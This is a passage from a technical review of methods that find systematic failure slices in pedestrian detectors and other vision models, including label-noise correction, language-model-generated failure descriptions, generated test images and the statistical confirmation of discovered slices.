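$$\delta_S\left(\frac{p_C\, p_{\neg C}}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1} - r_C\right) \;-\; \delta_{\neg S}\,\frac{(1-p_C)\,p_{\neg C}}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

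Here $r_C$ is the share of people in dark clothing whom CLIP labels "dark". The term $\delta_S$ is the difference in miss rate between wrongly and correctly labelled people in dark clothing, and $\delta_{\neg S}$ is the same difference for people in bright clothing. Measuring these differences takes a lot of manual work, especially for pairs of attributes, so the Systematic Weakness Detector leaves both terms out. A small denominator also magnifies these terms.

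Researchers who audit models for fairness face the same problem when they have to guess a person's group. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) similarly divides an observed gap between groups by an estimated distortion factor. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) gives an example where independence is plausible because the two models use different information, with one predicting race from a surname and the other predicting creditworthiness from income. The assumption is much harder to defend for driving images, since a pedestrian detector and CLIP use the same image.

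### Tests with known answers

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic table with 200,000 rows and nine yes-or-no attributes. They made errors more likely for certain attribute values, then replaced some of the true values with wrong ones. They ran the test 100 times at each of three levels of label quality and compared the slices the method found with those from a search using the true values. Of the 162 possible rules with one or two conditions, about 30 described weak slices.

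| Label quality | Precision of the two values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8–1.0 and 0.8–1.0 | All versions of the search found practically the same slices as the search with true values |
| Medium | 0.4–0.6 and 0.4–0.7 | The observed rates understated the differences, and the merged list found many more weak slices than the uncorrected search |
| Bad | 0.1–0.4 and 0.3–0.6 | The uncorrected search found only a few dominant slices, while the merged list found most of them but included more false ones |

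With medium and bad labels, the corrected error rates were either close to the true ones or too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when developers only use the list to choose what to inspect next, but an overestimate can also lead them to spend money collecting data for a weakness that doesn't exist.

The result for bad labels is less impressive than it looks. The two precision values in that row never add up to more than 1, so the labels were nearly always worse than random. A method can still use reliably reversed labels if the reversal is known. A vision-language model is more likely to give labels that are slightly better than random, which are harder to correct.

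The synthetic test was also designed so that wrong labels were unrelated to the model's errors. It shows that the correction works under this condition, but not how often the condition holds for real images.

The CelebA portraits used earlier to compare clustering methods are a harder test, because CLIP labelled real images and the true attributes are known. These are the model's error rates for four of the seven highest-ranked slices, all of them people in hats:

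| People in hats who are also | True | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 69% | 38% | 61% |
| Without a beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Young | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| Not smiling | 45% | 36% | 60% |

Across all seven slices, the observed rates were off by 16 percentage points on average and the corrected rates by 10. The corrected rates were too high for six of the seven slices. Women in hats, who have the highest true error rate, ranked second by the observed rates and third by the corrected ones.

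Without the validity check, the top slice was pale people in hats, although CLIP can barely recognise pale skin. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues had measured a precision of 0.07 for "pale" and 0.98 for "not pale" with the smaller version of CLIP, which gives a denominator of only 0.05 in the correction. With the check, the Systematic Weakness Detector discarded the slice.

### Results on road and rail images

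For the Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, which missed 5.7% of pedestrians overall, the five highest-ranked slices were:

| Rule | Pedestrians | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% |
| Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
| Not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% |
| Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| Not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% |

Gannamaneni and colleagues describe skin colour as a recurring attribute for both road models, but it appears in none of these five rules.

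On Cityscapes, by contrast, dark skin appears in all five slices. The SETR segmentation model failed on 1.5% of pedestrians overall and, after correcting for wrong labels, on 5.9% of those with dark skin. The rate was higher for dark-skinned pedestrians who were also adults (10.5%), wearing dark clothing (9.2%), women (9.0%) or not blurry (7.8%).

RailSem19 contains images taken from trains and trams. The model for this test, trained by an industrial partner, failed on 64% of pedestrians overall and, after correction, on 87% of young ones. The corrected failure rate for young people with dark skin was 100%. However, the results list this slice as 46 percentage points worse than average, which implies a rate of 110% before capping. The formula can produce values outside the range of 0 to 100%, and the denominator for this pair is only 0.18.

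The corrected rates can also contradict each other. On BDD100K, a miss rate of 21.0% among 508 pedestrians in dark clothing means about 107 misses, but the whole "not blurry" slice, which includes those pedestrians, has only about 98. On Cityscapes, the slice of adults with dark skin would contain 72 failures, but the larger slice of everyone with dark skin would contain only 59. The method corrects each rule separately, so the results can be inconsistent. Even the order of the slices in these lists is therefore uncertain.

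### How much the BDD100K result depends on the blur labels

All five BDD100K rules include "not blurry", the least reliable label in the table. A precision of 0.48 corresponds to 29 correct labels out of 60. The denominator is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19.

Gannamaneni and colleagues don't publish the observed miss rates for this attribute, so the check that follows is a separate calculation and not one of their results. It assumes that the detector missed 7% of the pedestrians labelled "not blurry" and 5% of those labelled "blurry". These rates roughly reproduce the published averages. The corrected rate is then

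$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.71 - 0.05 \times 0.52}{0.19} = 12.5\%$$

With 60 checks, a precision near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Moving the precision of "not blurry" by that amount in either direction changes the result considerably:

| Precision of "not blurry" | Denominator | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.25 | 10.7% |
| 0.48 | 0.19 | 12.5% |
| 0.42 | 0.13 | 15.9% |

The precision of "blurry" is also uncertain. Together, the two uncertainties give the denominator a standard deviation of about 0.085, so it is little more than two standard deviations from zero.

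The observed rates add further noise. Suppose 770 pedestrians are labelled "not blurry" and 1,470 "blurry", close to the published sizes. The gap of 2 percentage points between the groups then has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so it could be due to chance. The corrected miss rate of 12.5% has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points from this source alone.

The bigger concern is that CLIP's labelling errors may not be independent of the detector's misses. When a sharp object such as a parked car hides most of a blurry pedestrian, CLIP may label the crop "not blurry", and the detector may miss the person because of the occlusion. If the detector misses these wrongly labelled pedestrians only 3.5 percentage points more often than correctly labelled blurry ones, the true miss rate for sharp pedestrians is 5.7%, the same as the overall average, rather than 12.5%.

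With these rates, the formula implies that the detector misses only about 2% of blurry pedestrians, a sixth of the rate for sharp ones. This is surprising because blur normally makes people harder to detect, and the blur labels more likely reflect something other than blur. The occlusion part of the worst rule is more trustworthy because it comes from BDD100K's own annotations.

The Cityscapes result is less sensitive to the 60 checks because its denominator is 0.50. The published figures imply observed failure rates of about 3.7% for people labelled as having dark skin and 1.1% for everyone else. Raising or lowering the precision of "dark skin" by 0.06 keeps the corrected rate between 5.4% and 6.6%.

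The correction still assumes that labelling errors are independent of the model's failures. Almost half of the people CLIP labels as dark-skinned are not, and some of them may be standing in shadow. Suppose the model fails on 1% of people whatever their skin colour, but on 6% of light-skinned people whom CLIP mislabels because of shadow. The observed failure rate for the label "dark skin" would be 3.3%, and the formula would raise it to 5.3%, even though skin colour had no effect. An engineer should check the actual failures before deciding whether the model discriminates by skin colour.

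### How well newer models label driving scenes

Developers use vision-language models newer than CLIP for this kind of labelling. *M4World* (2026), a system that generates driving videos, uses one to label weather and time of day and to describe crops of nearby objects. Published tests suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the attribute.

Automatic labels for whole scenes are more accurate for some attributes than for others. In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models*, Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 257 hand-labelled scenes from Germany. The best model for each attribute was right 91% of the time on whether a person was present, 89% on glare, 77% on weather and 49% on the number of lanes. The models did worse on rare weather, so the best macro-F1 score for weather, which counts every weather type equally, was only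 38%.

On BDD100K, small networks trained on that dataset were still more accurate, with 77% against 75% for weather and 81% against 65% for the type of surroundings. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since BDD100K labels a scene "snowy" if there is snow on the ground, while Rivera and colleagues used the word only for falling snow. An engineer who compares automatic labels with existing ones should first make the definitions match, or the estimated precision will be too low.

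For finer details, accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt is written. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) collected ten images for each of 232 road, sign and weather conditions. GPT-4o recognised 40% of them when given one long list of conditions, and 73% when given five separate prompts that each covered one category and included step-by-step instructions. The five prompts used about 18 times as much text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well. Both models were already old when the study appeared, so current ones may do better.

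These percentages are recall, the share of real cases that a model finds, but the correction needs precision. Ünal and colleagues couldn't measure precision on their own images because each had only one label, even when it showed several conditions. On a street-scene dataset with fuller annotations and simpler categories, GPT-4o's precision was 0.82 and Gemini's was 0.71. Ünal and colleagues also left out pedestrians and other moving objects.

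Visibility matters most for missed pedestrians, and it remains difficult to label automatically. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an object was fully, partly or not visible in recordings that include rain, snow and fog. On camera images, GPT-5 was right 49% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%. A smaller model they trained for the task reached 70%. Gemini's score may be inflated because they had earlier used the same model to refine the reference labels, although people checked the final questions. At this accuracy, engineers should prefer occlusion labels from human annotators or LiDAR where they exist.

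Labels for attributes that involve movement are also unreliable. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) tested more than 25 models on short sequences of frames, with questions mainly about the motion of the camera car. The best model answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw the frames as an animation. The models did well on static objects but poorly on motion, so a label such as "pedestrian about to cross" needs more checking than "pedestrian with a bicycle".

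Newer models seem clearly better at labelling clothing. *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (Shukla and Sonalkar, 2026) reports a score of 64% for newer models on fashion photographs, and 21% for a simple classifier on CLIP-type embeddings. But the newer models scored only 34% at recognising when an attribute didn't apply. This would matter on the road, where a parked car often hides a pedestrian's legs. A model that names a trouser colour anyway produces wrong labels mainly for occluded people, whom the detector is also more likely to miss.

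Better labels make the denominator larger, but they don't guarantee that labelling errors are independent of the detector's errors. Rivera and colleagues found that models often mistook red tail lights for traffic lights in the dark, when a camera-based detector is also likely to struggle.

If there are few misses, an engineer can avoid the assumption altogether by labelling them by hand. The BDD100K test had only about 128 missed pedestrians. Someone could label all of them, plus a random sample of 300 detected pedestrians, and calculate

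$$p(e|S) = \frac{a\,\bar{e}}{a\,\bar{e} + b\,(1-\bar{e})}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the overall miss rate, $a$ is the share of missed pedestrians who have the attribute and $b$ is the share of detected pedestrians who have it. If 78% of the missed pedestrians and 33% of the detected ones were sharp, the miss rate for sharp pedestrians would be 12.5%, and the sample of 300 would add an uncertainty of only about 1 percentage point. This takes about 430 crops, compared with the 600 label checks that the Systematic Weakness Detector needs for its five CLIP attributes on BDD100K. Each crop takes longer because the person has to judge every attribute, but the same labels also work for combinations.

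## Writing failure descriptions with language models and testing them

The Systematic Weakness Detector can only find weaknesses tied to attributes that an engineer thought to list. A language model can write that list instead, or describe whole situations in which a perception model might fail. These suggestions are guesses, so a method also needs to check them against the perception model's actual errors.

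### Generated attributes in HiBug2

HiBug, an early method of this kind, used simple questions to ask a language model for attributes. The answers were often inconsistent. For images of people, the attribute "age" had the values "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices. Most attributes also described only the main object, not its surroundings.

*HiBug2*, which Chen, Zhao and Xu first posted as *DebugAgent*, has a GPT model write attributes for the object, the background and the whole image. It asks the model how pairs of images from the dataset differ, and which properties could cause a particular kind of error, such as a badly placed box. The model then drafts a list of values for each attribute, adds missing values after looking at part of the data, and labels every image, with "not visible" as an option when an attribute doesn't apply.

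The search works much like SliceLine's, with a minimum of ten units per rule. It also removes a rule if the model does better on it than on a shorter version of the same rule. For rules with four attributes, the search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

Chen, Zhao and Xu searched 2,481 KITTI images for groups of cars and pedestrians on which a detector's average IoU was at least 0.2 below its overall average. Using rules with three attributes each, they found 4,808 such slices for YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, the fewest of the four detectors. Thousands of rules are too many for an engineer to read, and the slices must overlap heavily because there are so few images.

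Fine-tuning a model to fix one slice can also change its accuracy on others. In a test on a bear classifier, fine-tuning on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears raised accuracy on that slice from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy on overlapping slices rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, but accuracy on unrelated slices fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

The worst tenth of the slices was largely the same for all four detectors, with an average overlap of 86%. For three image classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. Chen, Zhao and Xu conclude that detectors fail mainly because some objects are inherently hard to detect. KITTI's many misplaced ground-truth boxes may also contribute to the detectors' overlap, since a wrong box lowers the IoU of every detector.

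They also argue that a few wrong labels hardly change a slice's average, which is true, but errors add up across attributes. If each of three labels is right for 90% of the objects that receive it, and the mistakes are independent, only 73% of the objects in the slice have all three properties. Suppose the detector's IoU is 0.25 below average on those objects and average on the rest. The slice would then appear only 0.18 below average and miss the 0.2 cut-off.

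The slices were still useful for choosing training data. Fine-tuning the detector RTMDet-X on 500 extra images that matched the worst slices raised its mean average precision from 0.651 to 0.683. Images chosen by HiBug raised it to 0.673, and random images raised it to 0.655.

### How GH-ESD writes and scores descriptions

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Apple, 2025) introduced the method now called GH-ESD, which uses whole phrases instead of combinations of labels.

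The phrases come from two sources. For the first, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives only a short description of the task, such as "bicycle detection", and lists reasons why a model might fail at it. Some of its answers are specific enough to test directly, such as "bicycle at night". Others are broad, such as "bicycle occlusion", and need details from the data:

1. A vision-language model looks at marked objects in a sample of images and writes a caption for each that concentrates on the broad topic.
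2. The language model extracts values from the captions, such as "by a car" or "by a person", and merges duplicates.
3. It turns each value into a phrase, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".

A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then judges how well each object fits each phrase. The prompt gives the object's coordinates and asks for "yes" or "no". Before it answers, the model computes a number $z$, called a logit, for each possible next word. GH-ESD uses the logits of the two permitted answers to calculate a matching score for phrase $q$ and region $r$:

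$$s(q,r) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", the score is 0.88. If they are equal, it is 0.5. The score therefore keeps some of the model's uncertainty, which a plain yes or no would discard. On part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 0.47 with this score. It fell to 0.23 when they asked the model for a number directly, and to 0.18 when they also allowed "not sure".

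The score's accuracy depends on the model's answers. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes two reasons these models get simple visual questions wrong. In a perceptual failure, a linear classifier can't recover the answer from the model's last layer. In what the study calls a cognitive failure, the classifier can recover it, but the model still answers incorrectly. Both affect GH-ESD because it relies on the model's output. For an important phrase, an engineer could label some crops by hand and train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, which might avoid cognitive failures.

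### Testing whether errors rise with the score

GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as objects fit the phrase better, whereas HiBug2 applies a fixed cut-off. The error rate rose with better fit for "bicycle obscured by a person" but fell for "bicycle at night", so Zhang and colleagues rejected the second phrase, although night is a plausible cause of misses.

The test uses a series of windows, each containing all objects whose score is above a threshold that rises from one window to the next. In each window, the program fits a straight line to the error rate as a function of the score. It accepts the phrase if the largest positive slope from any window exceeds a limit.

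Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test for a consistently increasing trend, but a trend can have the largest slope without increasing consistently. The table gives invented miss rates for two phrases.

| Matching score | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30% | 15% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20% | 30% |

For phrase B, the miss rate rises steadily, with a slope of 0.5 in every window. For phrase A, it mostly falls, with slopes of −0.6, −0.4, 0 and 1.0 in the windows above 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The largest slope for phrase A is therefore twice that for phrase B, and a threshold of 0.75 would accept only phrase A.

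The narrowest window also contains the fewest objects, so chance affects it most. Suppose the detector misses 10% of objects regardless of their score, and each score range contains 50 objects. The slope in the last window will still exceed 0.5 about one time in five. Taking the maximum over several windows makes a false trend even more likely.

A later version of GH-ESD includes a variant based on Spearman's rank correlation. This measure replaces the scores and error rates with their ranks and runs from −1, for a steady fall, to 1, for a steady rise. Over the full range in the table, the correlation is −0.82 for phrase A and 1 for phrase B. The variant calculates the correlation at several scales, which helps only if it combines the results rather than keeping the highest.

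Rank correlation ignores the size of the change, so even a miss rate that rises steadily from 5.0% to 5.4% gets a correlation of 1. An engineer should therefore look at both the correlation over the full range and the difference in miss rate between objects that fit the phrase well and those that don't.

The choice between rank correlation and the largest slope made little difference on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each test kept the phrases that matched known weaknesses and rejected the others. The score was 0.78 with rank correlation and 0.77 with the largest slope, and the rank version remained stable after a correction for testing many phrases. The slope test scored a modest 3.7% higher on average than a fixed error-rate cut-off. Cases like phrase A may be rare in the benchmark.

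### The GESD benchmark

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark now called GESD from 12,116 images: 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, 3,769 street scenes from KITTI and 3,347 images of faces. They ran several detectors and a segmentation model on these images, and experts defined 42 error slices from the failures, 21 for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which objects belonged to each slice and correcting their outlines.

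In the first version, GH-ESD's top-ten precision on the detection slices was 0.42 higher than that of HiBug, the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues later added HiBug2, which reduced the lead to 0.10. The table gives precision for three list lengths, with HiBug2 using the same language model as GH-ESD.

| | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
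| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The two best methods are nearly tied on the first five objects, but GH-ESD's lists stay accurate further down, which matters to an engineer who wants to collect many examples of a failure.

GH-ESD and HiBug2 differ more in the length of their output. GH-ESD produced 102 phrases, of which 74% matched an expert slice, and together they covered 19 of the 21 expert detection slices (90%). HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of labels, of which 36% matched, and they covered 15 (71%). Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches. It had also written GH-ESD's phrases and may be biased towards its own wording, but this bias is unlikely to explain why HiBug2's list is 36 times as long.

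Most of the useful phrases came from general knowledge. GH-ESD's precision in the top ten was 0.62 when it used only phrases written from the task description, and 0.21 when it used only phrases based on captions. The language model never sees the detector's inner workings, and *CB-SLICE* criticises descriptions unconnected to the tested model's internal logic. For GESD, knowing what usually makes an object hard to detect was enough to find most of the slices, but a fault specific to one detector would probably be harder to guess.

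GESD is also cleaner than real test data because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the expert slices. A real detector makes thousands of scattered errors, which a search has to separate from the systematic ones. The replacement also erased any weakness that the experts overlooked, so the benchmark can't show whether a method finds failures that people miss.

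One result suggests that this cleaning inflates the scores. The phrase that best matched the slice "person in the car missed" was "out of focus person", with a precision of 0.9, even though it doesn't mention a car. No other detection slice concerns missed people, apart from missed faces, so after the cleaning every missed person in the data was in a car. If the ranking covered only errors, almost any phrase about people would have found the right slice. Precision measures whether a phrase retrieves the right objects, so a phrase can score well even if it describes the failure wrongly.

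Only eight of the 21 detection slices involve traffic, including partly hidden cars, trailers mistaken for trucks, and red signs mistaken for stop signs. None covers pedestrians in the street.

### Repairing a bicycle detector

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a discovered slice could help improve a detector. They scored the objects in COCO's training images against the phrase "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and marked each image containing an object that scored at least 0.9. They fine-tuned a Faster R-CNN detector with GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high losses. They defined each group by an object class and whether the image was marked. For comparison, they applied ordinary fine-tuning to the same detector, using all images with bicycles.

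| | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning with the marked slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The improvement is large, but it may not come from the slice. The run with the marked slice used a learning rate five times that of the ordinary run, so each update changed the network more.

The reweighting itself can't have had much effect. After each update, GroupDRO multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L}$, where $L$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ was 0.00001. Training took about 2,030 updates (ten passes through 3,252 images in batches of 16). If one group's loss stayed 1 higher than another's throughout training, its weight would end up only 2% higher. All groups started with equal weight regardless of their size, which favours rare groups and may have helped more.

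A run with the same learning rate and randomly marked images would show how much the phrase contributed. Results for partly hidden bicycles alone would also help, because the published figures cover all bicycles.

### Searching beyond the test set

*HiBug2* predicts error slices beyond the test set, either by replacing one label in a known error slice with the most similar value of the same attribute or by asking GPT for label combinations that are likely to cause errors. For YOLOv8 on KITTI, performance was 64.6% lower than overall on the slices predicted by substitution and 18.0% lower on those suggested by GPT. For an image classifier, however, performance dropped more on the slices GPT suggested.

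AdaVision searches a much larger collection with a person's help. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, describe the process:

1. The user enters a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web.
2. The model under test runs on the pictures, and the user marks some results as correct, wrong or off-topic.
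3. The program blends the embedding of the topic with those of up to three relevant pictures, preferably failures, and searches again.
4. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones, based on earlier topics with many failures and on questions such as what could make a stop sign hard to see.

In a 40-person study, participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain text search. Those who tested Google's commercial object detector found that it missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

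Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six household objects. They collected new images for each topic or caption and measured how often a strong image classifier failed on them. The average failure rate was 28.5% for AdaVision's topics, 7.3% and 8.6% for two versions of Domino, and 1.3% for ordinary photographs of the objects. These averages leave out captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, such as "a photo of setup by banana". Such captions made up 33% and 62% of the two Domino versions' output.

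The comparison favours AdaVision because its users could check a topic on new images and refine it before the final test. But an engineer can do the same with any discovered slice, and the result is a good reason to. One of Domino's captions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", made sense, yet the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

Fine-tuning on 600 of the images that AdaVision found raised the classifier's accuracy on new images of the same topics from 72.6% to 91.2%, without reducing its overall accuracy. The same number of ordinary photographs of the objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the gain came from having more training images. For a detector, someone would first have to draw boxes on the images, since AdaVision's users only mark results as right or wrong.

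Web photographs differ from the images a vehicle's camera records. Gao and colleagues note that any large unlabelled collection can replace LAION-5B, so a vehicle maker could search its own recordings. The resulting failure rate would still not show how often the detector fails in traffic, because the search selects for failures.

### Testing on generated images

An image generator can produce images of situations that no recording shows. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method developed at Bosch that does this. An engineer describes the operational design domain as a list of attributes and their values, and a program inserts each combination into a sentence. The generator Stable Diffusion then draws several images for each sentence. The classifier gives the intended class $y$ a probability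 $f(y \mid x)$ for each image $x$. PromptAttack ranks the combinations by the median of $1 - f(y \mid x)$, which a few badly drawn images hardly affect.

Generated images cover combinations of attributes better when the prompts name each combination. When Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images with the prompt "An image of a car", some of the 100 combinations of colour, background and car type almost never appeared. All of them were well represented when each combination had its own prompt.

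For minivans, five attributes gave 18,720 combinations of values. PromptAttack tested 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. At 16 images per combination, this took about 20,000 images instead of 300,000. Such a test can still miss a failure that depends on four or five particular values.

One weakness it found was in classifying images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 mistook 25% of these images for snowploughs, while ConvNeXt-B mistook only 1%. For a third classifier, changing one attribute, such as the colour, caused no errors, but making all the changes together caused 300 errors in 1,000 images. A plausible explanation is that snowploughs are often orange and their ploughs are hidden when seen from behind.

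*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) uses a captioning model to describe generated images on which a classifier fails, then tests each caption as a hypothesis on newly generated images. Because this method needs no preset domain, it can find conditions nobody listed, whereas PromptAttack lets the engineer control what it covers.

Researchers have extended the approach to object detectors in street scenes. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) reports that one detector labelled a purple coupé in fog as a suitcase. Small changes in the pose and size of objects corrected such errors, so a verbal description can be too coarse to identify the cause. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) therefore also controls the position, angle and size of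 every car. In scenes with two cars, the detector YOLOv5x6 did worse than an older Faster R-CNN model, although it scores higher on standard tests.

The main objection to all of these methods is that a model may fail on a generated image for reasons that don't apply to real ones. If the prompt asks for a minivan and the generator draws something else, PromptAttack counts an error even though the classifier is right not to label it a minivan. Such mismatches should be less common with newer generators, which follow prompts more faithfully than the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion used in these tests. Unnatural textures or edges could still cause errors even when the generator draws the right object.

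Metzen and colleagues checked the snowplow result on 16 real photographs that matched the description. Each classifier mistook six to eight of them for snowplows, so the weakness also appears in real images. But ConvNeXt-B, which had failed on only 1% of the generated images, failed on six of the 16 real ones, so the generated images had greatly understated its failure rate in this condition.

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, compared real and generated objects more directly. They took 179 street scenes with a real object on the road and replaced the object with generated ones, many of them odd mixtures of random concepts. Four of the five detectors can search for anything described in words, while the fifth, Faster R-CNN, takes no text. The table gives the miss rates of the four for the prompt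 "object on the street".

| Detector | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 9% | 26% |
| MDETR | 10% | 31% |
| YOLO-World | 26% | 49% |
| OmDet | 30% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79% | 38% |

Three detectors did much worse on the generated objects, one did slightly better and one did far better. The generated images would therefore mislead an engineer who used them to choose a detector. Faster R-CNN also reported about three times as many false boxes per generated image, so some of its extra hits may be luck. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Grounding DINO searched for "object", its miss rates were 14% and 16%.

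Mütze and colleagues also found that a generated object's location affected detection more than its type. Different objects were repeatedly missed in the same scenes. A search that varied only the object type would have overlooked the larger effect of location.

These objects were deliberately strange, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary road users. Mütze and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a strong correlation between synthetic and real test results for cars and pedestrians. Such a correlation would justify using generated images to decide which conditions to record first, but engineers still need real recordings to measure the miss rate.

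## Testing whether discovered slices are stable

Most slice discovery methods return a list of slices even if the detector has no weak group. Before acting on a slice, an engineer needs to know whether the method would still find it after an incidental change, such as different recordings, different search settings or a new training run of the detector.

### Five kinds of stability

| What changes | How to measure stability | What a failure suggests |
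|---|---|---|
| The data | Apply the same rule to new recordings and compare miss rates | The high miss rate was chance, or peculiar to the first recordings |
| The random seed of the search | Repeat the search on the same units and measure the overlap | The data fit many groupings about equally well |
| The settings of the search | Vary one setting at a time and measure the overlap | The slice reflects the engineer's choices as much as the detector |
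| The embedding | Search again with another network's embeddings and measure the overlap | Only one of the two networks represents what the members share |
| The detector | Train copies with other seeds and measure the slice's miss rate in each | The weakness belongs to one training run and may disappear or move after the next |

The overlap between slices $A$ and $B$ is again the Jaccard index, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. If two runs each return 60 pedestrians and share 45 of them, the overlap is 45/75 = 0.6. Large slices overlap more by chance: two random sets of 60 out of 1,000 pedestrians have an overlap of about 0.03, and two random halves of the test set about 0.33. New recordings contain different objects, so the engineer has to compare miss rates instead.

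Two runs can also return the same slices in a different order. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a study of language models, deals with this problem for features learned from a model's internal activity. It pairs the features from two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, then counts pairs with a similarity above 0.7 as matches. Across five seeds, 93.3% matched on average. The same procedure would work for slices, with overlap as the similarity measure.

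A clustering algorithm can return the same group of cyclists every time even if the detector handles cyclists well, so a high overlap doesn't show that a slice is weak. Some searches also have no randomness to test. SliceLine's search is exact, so it returns the same rules on every run with the same data and settings.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Nine yes-or-no attributes allow 162 rules with one or two conditions, as in the synthetic test of the Systematic Weakness Detector. Suppose each rule matches 60 objects, the slices are independent, and the detector misses 10% of objects everywhere. We would expect six misses per slice, but some slices will have more by chance. A single slice has a 1.46% probability of 12 or more misses, so the probability that at least one of the 162 reaches a miss rate of 20% is

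$$1 - (1 - 0.0146)^{162} \approx 91\%$$

On average, the worst slice has 12.9 misses, a rate of 21.6%. The detector has no weak group, but the search returns a slice with twice the normal miss rate. With 600 objects per slice, the worst slice's miss rate would be only about 13%.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. For 13 misses out of 60, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 34%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (2023) explains that such intervals lose their coverage guarantee when the same outcomes are used both to choose a group and to measure it.

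Medical statisticians face this problem when they look for the patients who benefit most from a treatment. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) calls it the winner's curse, meaning that the largest estimated effect tends to overstate the largest true effect. It also affects slices where the model really is weak. A slice with a true miss rate of 20% is more likely to top the list if it happens to show 27% in the test data than if it shows 15%.

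### Confirming a slice on separate data

The standard remedy is to search in one set of data and measure in another:

1. Divide the recordings into a discovery set and a confirmation set before searching.
2. Search the discovery set and choose a short list of slices.
3. Fix the membership test for each slice, including every threshold.
4. Apply the tests to the confirmation set and count the objects and misses.
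5. Calculate how likely each result would be by chance, and correct for the number of slices on the short list.

Clustering methods can bias the third step. Domino, for example, uses the detector's prediction when it assigns a unit to a slice. If an engineer assigned new units the same way, misses would tend to go into the slice because they are misses, and its miss rate would be high by construction. The membership test for the confirmation set must therefore ignore the outcome, which for Domino means assigning new units by their embeddings alone.

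Suppose five slices reach the confirmation set, where each matches 60 objects and the normal miss rate is 10%. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing at least as many misses as the slice had if its true miss rate is also 10%.

| Slice | Misses | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| B | 12 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| C | 11 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| D | 9 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
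| E | 6 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

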